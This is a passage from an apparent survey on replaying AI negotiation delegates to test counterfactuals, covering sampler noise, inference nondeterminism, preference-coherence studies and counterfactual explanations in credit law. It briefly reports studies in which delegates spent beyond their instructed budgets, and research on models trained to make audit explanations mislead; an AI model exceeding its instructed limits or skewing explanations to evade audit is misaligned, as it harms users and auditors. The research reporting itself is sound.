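With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the bounds are 0.3/0.7 and 0.6/0.7, or 43% and 86%. The formula requires the price to be independent of the draw, which holds here because the seller couldn't see the delegate's generator. The bounds can't be narrowed without a further assumption. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) restates this result and builds on it.

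The upper end corresponds to a delegate that accepts $480 on tickets 1 to 3 and $470 on tickets 4 to 9. Its acceptance rates are still 30% and 60%, but six of the seven tickets that lead to a refusal at $480 now lead to acceptance at $470. An ordinary sampler could produce this pattern. Suppose the sampler lists the options from most to least likely before it draws a number between 0 and 1. At $480, refusing comes first and covers 0 to 0.7. At $470, accepting comes first and covers 0 to 0.6. A refusal at $480 means that the number was below 0.7, and six-sevenths of that range leads to acceptance at $470. Top-p sampling, a common setting that excludes unlikely tokens, sorts tokens in this order to decide which to exclude.

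So logged draws give a definite answer, but only for the sampler that used them. Two delegates could have the same acceptance curve and the same logged number and still differ on whether they would have taken $470. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes in which reordering them changes the counterfactual. In the text experiments, Chatzi and colleagues also tried replacing Gumbel-max with a sampler that lays the probabilities end to end in a fixed order. Reused noise still kept the text closer to the original than new noise did, but not as close as under Gumbel-max.

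Someone who holds the first view can reply that the question is then about a detail of the software that nobody chose for its effect on prices, rather than about how the delegate bargains. This seems right if the user wants to understand the delegate. But the sampler was also part of the system that refused $480. If the sampler's code and draws survive, what that system would have done at $470 is as definite as the output of any other program.

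### Carrying over the meaning of a move

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object to token-level methods for a different reason. They imagine an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. They then ask what it would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the token-level noise makes option 2 more likely because the agent chose that token before, even though the obvious conclusion from the bear scene is that the agent is cautious. A delegate that picks its moves from a numbered menu would have this problem whenever the order of the menu changed. In free text, reusing the noise might preserve some of the delegate's wording but not how firmly it was bargaining.

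Their remedy adds a variable Y for the action's meaning, such as "cautious" or "courageous". The investigator infers the noise behind the observed meaning, uses that noise to find the likely meaning in the changed situation, and then favors actions that fit it. The method needs only samples from the model, so it works through an ordinary paid service.

Pona and colleagues compared the two approaches on 250 short biographies by GPT2-XL, after altering the model so that it wrote about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token-level noise and in 4% with their method. In a test on Reddit comments, they replaced one word of the prompt, and the most likely emotion changed in 32% of cases with token-level noise and in 2% with their method.

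These numbers are less impressive than they look, since the test measures whether the meaning is preserved and the method is designed to preserve it. They also don't show that the agent would have acted that way. In a negotiation, the answer can depend on how the investigator describes the move. Describing the round-four move as "refuses the seller's price" makes the method more likely to produce a refusal at $470, while describing it as "holds out for less than $475" makes an acceptance more likely. Both descriptions fit the log. Fresh re-runs don't help to choose between them either, because Pona and colleagues' method provably reproduces the ordinary rates once it averages over the noise.

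The method is still useful when the investigator has independent grounds for a label, such as an instruction to hold out for a discount. But by design it bypasses the process that generated the delegate's words, so it can't establish what the software would have output.

### Why the same seed may not reproduce the run

Same-draw replay also assumes that the model assigns exactly the same probabilities when it reads the same text again. Commercial services often don't reproduce those probabilities exactly, even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token and makes no random draws. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, describes a test in which the company sent one prompt about Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the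 first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting the enormous number gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting the enormous number from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

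The order varies because a server processes requests from many users in batches. Batch size affects how the software splits up its sums, which slightly changes each token's score. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can alter which one is chosen, and everything written afterwards may differ. A delegate's refusal could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment, which no log of the negotiation would record.

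Rounding would rarely matter for a single accept-or-refuse draw, since the random number would have to fall almost exactly on the boundary. It is more likely to matter when the model reasons at length, because each token is another draw that rounding could change. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, 500 tokens would have a 39% chance of at least one change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that such differences are especially pronounced in reasoning models, and that changing the number or type of processors can alter the answers.

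Engineers can fix much of this, but the fixes slow the system down. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a set of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the fix. *LLM-42* (2026) instead lets the server run at full speed, checks the tokens afterwards and goes back to redo any that don't match. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead of that approach is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need reproducible answers. A provider could therefore offer it for negotiations without slowing other requests. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the Thinking Machines fix still ties the result to one type of processor, and presents a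 system that gives identical results on different types. This could matter if a dispute reaches an investigator after the provider has replaced its machines.

An investigator can check for this problem by running the null edit, a same-draw replay that keeps the original $480. If it doesn't reproduce the delegate's message word for word, a replay at $470 can't show what would have happened on that occasion. Even an exact match covers only the delegate's side. To follow the negotiation further, the investigator would also need the seller's noise. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) infers this kind of noise for an agent's surroundings, but in a different setting.

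### When the difference matters

The fresh re-run rate is the right number for a user deciding whether to use the delegate again, because the next negotiation will have new random draws, and the noise behind the old refusal doesn't help predict them. Hydari and Iqbal likewise recommend measuring a deployed agent's behavior over many runs and reserving seeded runs for tests and incident investigations.

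A claim for compensation concerns one occasion. In medical malpractice, as Oberst and Sontag note, the patient has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach of the standard of care. Suppose the user sues a marketplace whose software misreported the seller's price as $480 when it was $470, and the court asks whether the delegate would more probably than not have bought the bicycle at the correct price. The estimated probability is 60% from fresh re-runs but 43% from the Gumbel-max calculation, so the two methods give opposite answers. The acceptance rates alone are consistent with any probability from 43% to 86%, so they can't show whether it is above 50%.

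The disagreement shrinks at prices further from the one the delegate refused. The table uses the ladder's acceptance rates, with 30% at $480.

| Price in place of $480 | Fresh re-run | After the refusal, with monotonicity | After the refusal, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $470 | 60% | 43% | 86% |
| $460 | 84% | 77% | 100% |
| $450 | 95% | 93% | 100% |

If the true price had been $460 or $450, every method would show that the delegate would probably have accepted, and nobody would need the original draws. The second view is right that a fresh re-run rate can't establish what would have happened on one occasion, but a court may not need to know exactly. A user without access to the draws can still calculate the range from the runs on the price ladder alone. With only 100 runs at each price, though, the 43% has a margin of error of about 16 points.

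The distinction also affects who should receive compensation when many users have the same complaint. Suppose the marketplace showed $480 instead of $470 to 1,000 users whose delegates had all reached the same point. About 300 delegates bought and 700 refused, while at the correct price about 600 would have bought. A regulator could work out from fresh re-runs that the error caused a net loss of roughly 300 sales, but not which users lost a purchase. Under monotonicity, where every delegate that bought at $480 would also have bought at $470, 300 of the 700 refusals were lost purchases. At the other extreme, 600 of them were, and the 300 delegates that bought at $480 would have refused at $470. To identify the users, the regulator would need each delegate's stored draws, the code of the sampler that used them, and a server that can repeat the original arithmetic.

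## The case that there may be no stable rule to recover

A price ladder gives acceptance rates for any delegate, whether or not the delegate has a rule for judging prices. Sceptics suspect that many have none. A language model has been trained on many accounts of haggling, and it may continue the bicycle negotiation the way such negotiations usually go. Suppose it has learned to settle about a fifth below the first asking price. When the seller opens at $600, this habit puts the threshold near $480, close to the $473 on the ladder. An opening price of $700 would have moved the threshold to about $560, well above the user's limit. The original ladder can't distinguish this habit from a judgment about what the bicycle is worth.

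Sceptics can accept that the delegate takes $470 in about six replays out of ten. They doubt that anyone can use that result to predict what it will do in the next negotiation, or even in this one with the messages reworded.

### Three meanings of a delegate's limit

The bicycle delegate's "limit" could mean any of three prices: the instructed $500, the round-four threshold of $473, or the $550 that the deal might be worth to the user. An investigator who reports a single number has to say which price it is, because evidence about one may reveal little about the others.

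Delegates depart from their instructions most visibly when they overspend. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 real products at five budget levels. Buyers were told to accept only deals within their budget, yet the out-of-budget rate ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Even o3, the strongest negotiator overall, had a rate of 2.73%. Some of the recorded violations may be misreadings, because another model judged from the conversations whether the parties had agreed and at what price.

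Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a case in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically cost $1,000, and the buyer's delegate bought it for $900. Replays could show whether the delegate usually accepted $900 at that point or had made a rare slip. Either way, the purchase would not show that the phone was worth $900 to the buyer.

The instructed limit can also affect how hard a delegate bargains. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with generous budgets tended to accept a price as soon as it fell within budget, although they were instructed to get the lowest price possible. The average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels. Part of that gap may arise because a buyer with a very low budget can only stay within it by getting a large discount. Still, a user who raises the limit from $500 to $600 to avoid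 losing the bicycle may get a delegate that settles sooner.

Sometimes a limit on the negotiator's behavior comes from the software around the model. In the simulated market of *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the program blocks any purchase above the buyer's budget and makes the model choose again, so the buyer never overspends, even if the model tries to. To learn how the model itself behaves, an investigator needs a record of the blocked attempts, or replays with the check switched off.

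The deal's value to the user is harder to establish, because the delegate may have to guess it from a few sentences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such guesses are consistent with each other. They gave six models a short description of a person's preferences and asked for dollar amounts in two ways. In one, the models estimated the most the person would pay for an item. In the other, they were shown two items with prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

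If each item has a single value to the user, the most they would pay for each of two items determines the price cut that would make them equally attractive. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $520 for a bicycle priced at $480, and up to $450 for another priced at $430. The first purchase gains the user $40 and the second $20, so the second would have to be $20 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model answers $50 when asked directly for that price cut, no single pair of values fits all its answers.

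The two kinds of answer disagreed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were both above 80%. Ford and colleagues also found the set of values that best fit each model's answers, which left a typical error of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. They didn't ask people the same questions, and people also answer such questions inconsistently. But a delegate that relies on its own estimate of the bicycle's value could reach a different price depending on how it frames the question to itself.

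### A fixed schedule of offers

The sceptics' strongest evidence comes from bargaining. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Raad Bin Tareaf had twelve models play the responder in an ultimatum game over 100 points. Each model faced offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with twenty games at each offer. In the standard version, a responder that refused got nothing. In the altered version, it got a guaranteed 40 points, so a responder maximising its points would refuse any lower offer.

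The altered version can separate calculation from memory. People often refuse offers below about a third of the total, and models may have read about this. A model that copies the human pattern and a model that follows the payoffs will both refuse offers below 30 and accept offers above 40, so only offers in between can distinguish them. Bin Tareaf first let each model respond to offers from another copy of itself, but seven of nine models never faced an offer in that range. The fixed schedule solved this problem.

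| What happened to the threshold when refusing paid 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| It was where the payoffs required | R1-Distill |
| It moved in the right direction | Qwen3-14B (from 25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (from 33 to 40) |
| It moved in the wrong direction | Qwen2.5-14B (from 33 to 10), Mistral (from 50 to 45) |
| It appeared for the first time, at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| It didn't move | Three models |
| There was none | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama-3.1 |

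R1-Distill, the only model in the group with special training in reasoning, refused offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which left it 7 and 3 points worse off. Bin Tareaf concludes that the model had memorized the human boundary. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even taking 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. Phi-3 and Llama-3.1 refused too rarely and too irregularly to have a threshold. Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 refused almost every offer in the standard version, where accepting always earns more points than refusing.

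An average refusal rate would hide these differences, because it would make a model that accepts everything seem to follow the human script and a model that refuses everything seem to follow the payoffs.

Some of the classifications are open to question. Bin Tareaf counts Qwen2.5-7B's move to 40 as falling short, but with so few offers on the schedule, 40 is hard to distinguish from the right answer. Qwen3-8B might also have a preference that the experiment wasn't designed to detect, such as maximizing the players' combined points. If the proposer gets nothing after a refusal, accepting 10 points gives the two players 100 in total, while refusing gives them 40, so a responder with that preference would accept every offer.

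Other research suggests that models do differ in what they pursue. BFI's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a research brief from the University of Chicago, describes three modes of play in the ultimatum game. Some models keep as much as they can when proposing and accept minimal amounts when responding. Others refuse low offers as people do, and a third group gives away considerably more than half. A model in the first group would have no visible threshold in Bin Tareaf's standard version, because even 10 points is better than nothing. A threshold should appear only if refusing an offer also earns it points.

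Bin Tareaf also tested whether models respond to details that carry no information. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate, he swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two actions. Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points and Llama-3.1's by 40. Most changes in presentation had much smaller effects. In the games where he could test for significance, they made a detectable difference in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes in content, such as giving the agent a selfish persona, made one in 56 of 111.

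None of those comparisons came from the ultimatum game, so they don't show that acceptance thresholds are equally fragile. But a delegate's tools also come in a list, which an investigator can reorder before running the price ladder again. If the threshold moves from $473 to $490, the original number depended partly on the order of the tools.

### The outside-option test

Bin Tareaf concludes from the experiment that, in general, a threshold is evidence of a preference only if it exists and moves with the incentive. In a negotiation, the incentive to refuse depends on the outside option, which is what a party gets by walking away. In a replay, an investigator can change the outside option without changing the earlier rounds.

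For the bicycle, the investigator can insert a private message from the user just before the delegate's decision in round four. The message says that the seller's next price is final and that a nearby shop has the same bicycle for $460. Refusing is now worth b − 460, the gain from buying at the shop, where b is again the reservation price. The delegate should therefore accept a price p when

b − p ≥ b − 460, which means p ≤ 460

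The reservation price b cancels out, so the investigator knows where the threshold should be without knowing b. The investigator then repeats the ladder with the shop's price at $480, and again with no shop. If b is $500, a delegate that compares its options should produce sharply different results from one with a fixed habit of settling around $473.

| Shop's price | Threshold if the delegate compares its options | Threshold if it follows the habit |
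|---|---|---|
| No shop | $500 | $473 |
| $480 | $480 | $473 |
| $460 | $460 | $473 |

The test would take around 200 replays, at about 60 well-placed replays per row. A delegate with no threshold would accept at about the same rate across the ladder, or at rates that rise and fall without a pattern.

A delegate might also drift toward any number it has just read. To check this, the investigator can change the message to say that the shop sold its last bicycle yesterday for $460. The user can no longer buy at that price and the seller's price is still final, so the threshold should stay at $500. If it falls to $460, the delegate is responding to the number rather than to the option of buying at that price.

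Passing the test would show that the delegate weighs a price against the alternative. It wouldn't reveal the reservation price, because b has canceled out. To find b, the investigator would have to keep raising the shop's price until the threshold stopped rising with it.

A failure would support the sceptics, at least for this delegate. The ladder's acceptance rates would still hold for round four, but the investigator would have no good reason to call $473 the delegate's valuation or to expect the same threshold with a different prefix.

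### Whether larger models have coherent preferences

An obvious objection to Bin Tareaf is that the models were too weak. All twelve were open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and he switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models. The one model with reasoning training passed. The games were also one-shot, with no user or item. Bin Tareaf agrees that the results don't establish how frontier models behave.

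Evidence from leading models in similar games is mixed. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026) compares ten leading models' offers in an ultimatum game with their offers in a dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. Only five offered more when the other player could refuse. This is a weaker test than changing the responder's outside option, because a model that already gives away half in the dictator game has little reason to offer more.

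Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the best-known case that preferences become more coherent as models grow. They took 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They gave each event a score and checked how well the scores predicted a model's other choices. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also had fewer cycles, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles.

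In one of their experiments, which resembles a price ladder, models chose between $1,000 now and various amounts after a delay of up to 60 months. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to find the amount at which each model was indifferent. GPT-4o's answers gave a smooth relationship between delay and value. But the main analysis left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve, which a sceptic would want to count.

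In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting scores to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. They took 100 outcomes of the same kind, wrote seven versions of each from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse one. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. When they compared the versions with unrelated statements, only about 60% of the seven-step curves of choice rate rose or stayed level at every step. The figure was 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on and 59% for GPT-5.4.

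This is a strict standard, since one different choice out of twenty can create a dip that makes a curve fail. The curves mostly rose, and a smoothed version without dips fitted them well. A delegate with this pattern would accept $450 far more often than $500 but might accept $480 slightly more often than $470. An investigator could still estimate its threshold roughly, but couldn't rely on the fitted curve to predict its response to a $10 change.

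Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 rose from 25% to 58% with reasoning on, overtaking the full-size model without reasoning, which scored 41%. This fits R1-Distill's success in the ultimatum game. But reasoning didn't help every model, and GLM-4.5, an open model, fell from 80% to 71% with it on.

Both experiments asked models about imaginary outcomes, so nothing depended on the answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles, which supports Mazeika and colleagues. Several models also strongly favored an option because of its position in the prompt, a bias that Wang and colleagues removed statistically before scoring the preferences. That is reasonable for studying what a model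 prefers, but a model negotiating for a user decides with the bias included, so a replay should measure it.

Even a consistent ranking of outcomes may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, obtained rankings from seven models, and these rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the preferred text 77% of the time.

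Zhou and Ackerman's result means that an investigator can't establish how a delegate bargains by asking the underlying model to rank deals in a questionnaire. It doesn't imply that a delegate will ignore prices, because in bargaining, unlike in essay writing, the choice between accepting and refusing directly determines the outcome. The investigator has to run the outside-option test inside the negotiation, with the delegate's original instructions and reasoning setting, since a model that passes with reasoning on may fail with it off.

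## The case that the smallest outcome-changing difference is enough, as in algorithmic auditing

Suppose the bicycle delegate fails the outside-option test, and the investigator gives up on finding a rule behind its refusals. The user can still ask what change would have led the delegate to buy the bicycle. Some researchers who study automated decisions about credit and insurance think this answer is all an affected person needs. On this fourth view, a replay only needs to find a small change that turns the refusal into a purchase.

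### The refused loan

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that turns down a loan application. The bank tells the applicant that it refused because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000. This explanation identifies one fact and a value of that fact that would have changed the result, without describing how the bank's software weighs income against everything else.

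Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. To contest the refusal, the applicant can check the income on file. If the bank recorded £30,000 and she earns £45,000, she has a good case, and she doesn't need to know why income affects the software's decision. Without the explanation, she might have to check thousands of records for the error that mattered. Similarly, a user who learns that the delegate would have bought the bicycle at a slightly lower price has a reason to check whether the marketplace showed the delegate the right price.

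To find an explanation, a computer searches for an altered case x′ that is close to the real case x but gets a different decision. It looks for the x′ that minimizes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the software's score for the altered case, y′ is the desired score, and d measures the distance between the two cases. The first term penalizes a change that doesn't produce the desired score, and the second penalizes a large change. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the search raises it until the score is close enough to y′.

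In the bicycle negotiation, x is the $480 asking price, and f can be the acceptance probability from the price ladder. Let y′ be one half and measure distance in dollars. When λ is 50, the best x′ is still $480, because any price cut increases the second term by more than it reduces the first. The best x′ is about $476 when λ is 200 and about $473.50 when λ is 1,000. As λ grows, x′ approaches the acceptance threshold of $473. So if only the price can change, the counterfactual explanation is that the seller asked about $7 too much, which is the same information as the threshold.

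The two methods differ when several features can change, because the investigator then has to compare changes of different kinds. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of its values from their median, and adding up the results. A change then counts as smaller if the feature varies a lot. This measure also favors explanations that alter only one or two features, which makes them easier to understand.

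"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" shows how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For each student, the paper looks for the closest case that would receive an average prediction. One student with an above-average prediction had an earlier grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. Under the simplest distance measure, the closest case had a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. Under the measure the paper recommends, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

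For the Black students in this example, the explanations included a change of race, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. As Wachter and colleagues point out, an explanation without a change of race doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Similarly, an explanation that mentions only the seller's price can't rule out that the delegate also responded to the seller's name.

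### What the EU Court of Justice accepted

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. An Austrian court asked the EU's Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

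The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. They added that the Austrian court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. This kind of explanation is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed.

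But the judges only offered this as a possibility for the Austrian court to consider. Their ruling requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it applied, and a single changed input reveals little about either. The company's account of its scoring suggested that the customer was creditworthy, although the operator had refused her as a bad risk. The judges held that if the two results differed, the company had to explain why. Telling her that a different address would have helped, for example, wouldn't explain the difference.

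This right also probably doesn't cover a lost bicycle, because it applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. If a dispute over a delegate did qualify, the provider couldn't refuse to answer just by citing trade secrets. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release about the judgment, a company that claims trade-secret protection must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

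### Several small changes to one negotiation

Suppose the investigator replays round four of the bicycle negotiation with one change at a time and gets these invented results:

| Change | How often the delegate accepts |
|---|---|
| None (the seller asks $480) | 29% |
| The seller asks $472 | 53% |
| The seller calls $480 the final price | 66% |
| The user privately adds, "I need it by Saturday" | 71% |
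| The marketplace announces that round four is the last | 90% |

Each change turns a probable refusal into a probable purchase, so each could serve as an explanation. To say which is smallest, the investigator has to compare $8, a few words from the seller, a sentence from the user and two lost rounds.

If we divide each change by the median absolute deviation, which change is smaller depends on the marketplace, even if the delegate and its log are identical. In a marketplace where asking prices for similar bicycles typically differ from the median by $40 and the number of rounds by one, the $8 price cut has a size of 0.2 and the loss of two rounds a size of 2, so the price cut is smaller. If prices typically differ by $4 and the number of rounds by four, the sizes are 2 and 0.5, so the shorter deadline is smaller. There is also no obvious way to measure how much a sentence typically varies.

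If the delegate is partly random, the investigator also has to decide what counts as a different decision. The same acceptance curve gives three different price cuts, depending on that choice. Cutting the price by $7 from $480 makes acceptance as likely as refusal. Given that the delegate refused $480, the cut has to be about $12 to make acceptance more likely than not on the original random draws, assuming that a lower price never turns an acceptance into a refusal with the same draws. For the delegate to accept nine times out of ten in fresh re-runs, the cut has to be about $25.

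The smallest change is also the hardest to verify. Showing that the 53% acceptance rate at $472 is really above 50% would take about 1,000 replays. Fitting a curve reduces the number of replays needed for prices, but sentences have no such curve, so each wording needs its own replays.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) avoids this problem by looking for large effects. Its system, CHIVE, searches for unexpected behavior by language models, mostly in response to prompts from real conversations, and then looks for edits to the prompt that remove it. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short program that had a function with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. After CHIVE renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The edit explains the error well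 enough to be useful, although nobody looked inside the model.

Another AI agent chooses the edits and runs 5 to 15 experiments for each behavior, at a total cost of about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behavior only if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moves the rate by at most 15. By this standard, only the announcement of the last round would explain the bicycle refusal. A price cut would have to be about $18 to qualify. They also filter out cases in which trivial rewording shifts the output for no apparent reason, such as the heroine of a story changing from Sarah to Anna. That makes sense when testing explanations, but a sceptic would want to know how many of a delegate's refusals also shifted with trivial rewording.

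### Which changes are useful to the user

The loan example seems helpful because the applicant can imagine earning more. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that this usefulness depends on easily overlooked assumptions, including that a person can change the named feature without changing anything else. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job loses her years of service with her old employer, and the lender may refuse her again because of that. If she waits for a raise instead, her years of service grow, and she may need less extra income than the lender told her.

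Raising the bicycle user's limit in round four creates a similar problem, because the delegate made its earlier offers under the old limit. Wachter and colleagues allow explanations that change several variables together, which would help if someone knew how the variables were related. With a delegate, the investigator can learn how they are related by rerunning the whole negotiation.

Some changes are outside the user's control. The user couldn't have made the seller ask $472, so the price explanation is more useful to a seller who wants to make a sale. The user could have sent the message about Saturday, but advice that works for one purchase may be bad for others. A user who puts "I need it by Saturday" into the delegate's standing instructions might get the next bicycle but overpay for a sofa. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about an applicant who could get a loan by staying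 in her job but wants to leave it for better health insurance.

They also object that explanations often treat outcomes as yes or no, although a lender also sets an interest rate. An applicant may learn how to get an expensive loan but nothing about getting a cheap one. In the bicycle negotiation, announcing the last round leads to a purchase at $480, and the price cut leads to one at $472. A user who wanted to pay no more than $460 might not consider either explanation an answer.

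The lender may also have retrained its model by the time the applicant has raised her income. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could treat the explanation as a promise and grant the loan anyway. A delegate's provider can't promise a purchase, because the seller has to agree, but it could keep the old version of the model available for a while.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that whoever gives the explanation can choose one that serves their own interests. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could choose the explanation that leads to the most profitable loan. On the invented results, a delegate's provider could similarly choose among three true explanations. It could tell the user that the seller asked $8 too much, which makes the seller responsible, or that the user never mentioned Saturday, which makes the user responsible. It could also admit that the delegate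 refused an acceptable price because two rounds remained, but that would invite a complaint about the delegate.

One remedy, which Wachter and colleagues also recommend, is to give people several different explanations and let them pick the one that suits their circumstances. Another is to let them try out changes themselves. Barocas and colleagues warn that enough explanations would reveal the whole model, which lenders want to keep secret. Providers have less reason to hide a delegate's behavior from its own user, but a seller who obtained the same explanations could learn what the delegate will pay.

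Even a complete list might omit what mattered most. Under US credit law, lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, usually no more than four. An official interpretation allows lenders to choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have altered the result. The delegate might have refused $480 mainly because the seller had lowered the price in every round and seemed likely to do so again. An $8 price cut would still have changed its decision, but someone who heard only about the $8 would misunderstand how it bargains.

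The explanations can be true despite these objections, but someone still has to decide which changes to consider, and the right choice depends on the purpose. For example, a user disputing the displayed price needs to know about the price, while one rewriting the instructions needs to know about the message.

### Steering the search

A dishonest provider might build a model that produces misleading explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained such models on data about loans and violent crime. Their models would pass an audit that checks whether rejected men and women have to make equally large changes to get a better result. But when they altered the favored group's data very slightly, the search for changes that would reverse the decision found much smaller ones. In one loan example, adjusting the men's ages by half a year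 was enough. Across the tests, the required changes became 2 to 20 times smaller, and the models were no less accurate.

The trick works because common search methods start near the real case and repeatedly take whatever small step improves the formula. They can therefore stop at a solution that is better than its immediate neighbors but much worse than one farther along. Slack and colleagues trained the model so that a search from the ordinary data stopped at a distant solution, while a search from the altered data found a close one.

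They found that starting the search from randomly varied points, allowing fewer features to change and using a simpler model all made manipulation harder. A price ladder already varies only one feature, the price, and it doesn't need a step-by-step search because it tests the whole range. A search through possible messages is easier to manipulate, because the seller could have written countless sentences and whoever chooses which to test affects the explanation. A provider that wanted to blame the seller could test 50 rewordings of the seller's message and none of the user's instructions. The user would be safer if an independent investigator chose the edits.

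*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual explanation, in two basic forms. Necessary reasons are short and informative but don't always exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but can be very numerous, especially when each feature has many possible values. Both are generally impractical to compute except in restricted settings, such as when every feature is a yes-or-no fact. A loan file with 20 entries may be close to that, but a conversation isn't. Even an honest investigator who can show that a particular sentence would have changed the delegate's decision can't realistically show that no smaller edit would have done so.

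### From one decision to a sequence

Replay overlaps with counterfactual explanation, since replay is used to test changes and counterfactual explanation to decide which changes to report. But auditors developed counterfactual explanations for decisions that differ from a negotiation in several ways.

| | Explaining a credit decision | Replaying a negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What small change would have reversed this decision? | What would the delegate have done after this change, and how often? |
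| Access needed | The applicant's data and the ability to run the model | The prefix, the instructions and settings, and the same version of the model |
| Scope | One decision | One move or the rest of the negotiation |
| Output | Usually the same for the same data | Partly random, so each change needs many runs |
| Another party | Nobody responds to the altered data | The counterparty may respond differently |
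| What the person can do | Correct the data, contest the refusal or apply again | Check the record, complain or rewrite the instructions |

For credit decisions, Wachter and colleagues suggest either computing explanations when the software makes the decision or keeping a copy of the model to compute them later. The first option would suit delegates well, because a provider could run a few dozen replays straight after an important refusal, while the model version and the delegate's files are still unchanged.

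*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends counterfactual explanation to an agent that makes a long series of decisions. The agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and it has learned by trial and error to keep two of the tanks at set levels. Raising the level in one tank can disturb another, so a change that looks good at first may do harm later. A group of language models turns a user's plain-language question into a change, simulates the tanks and explains the result.

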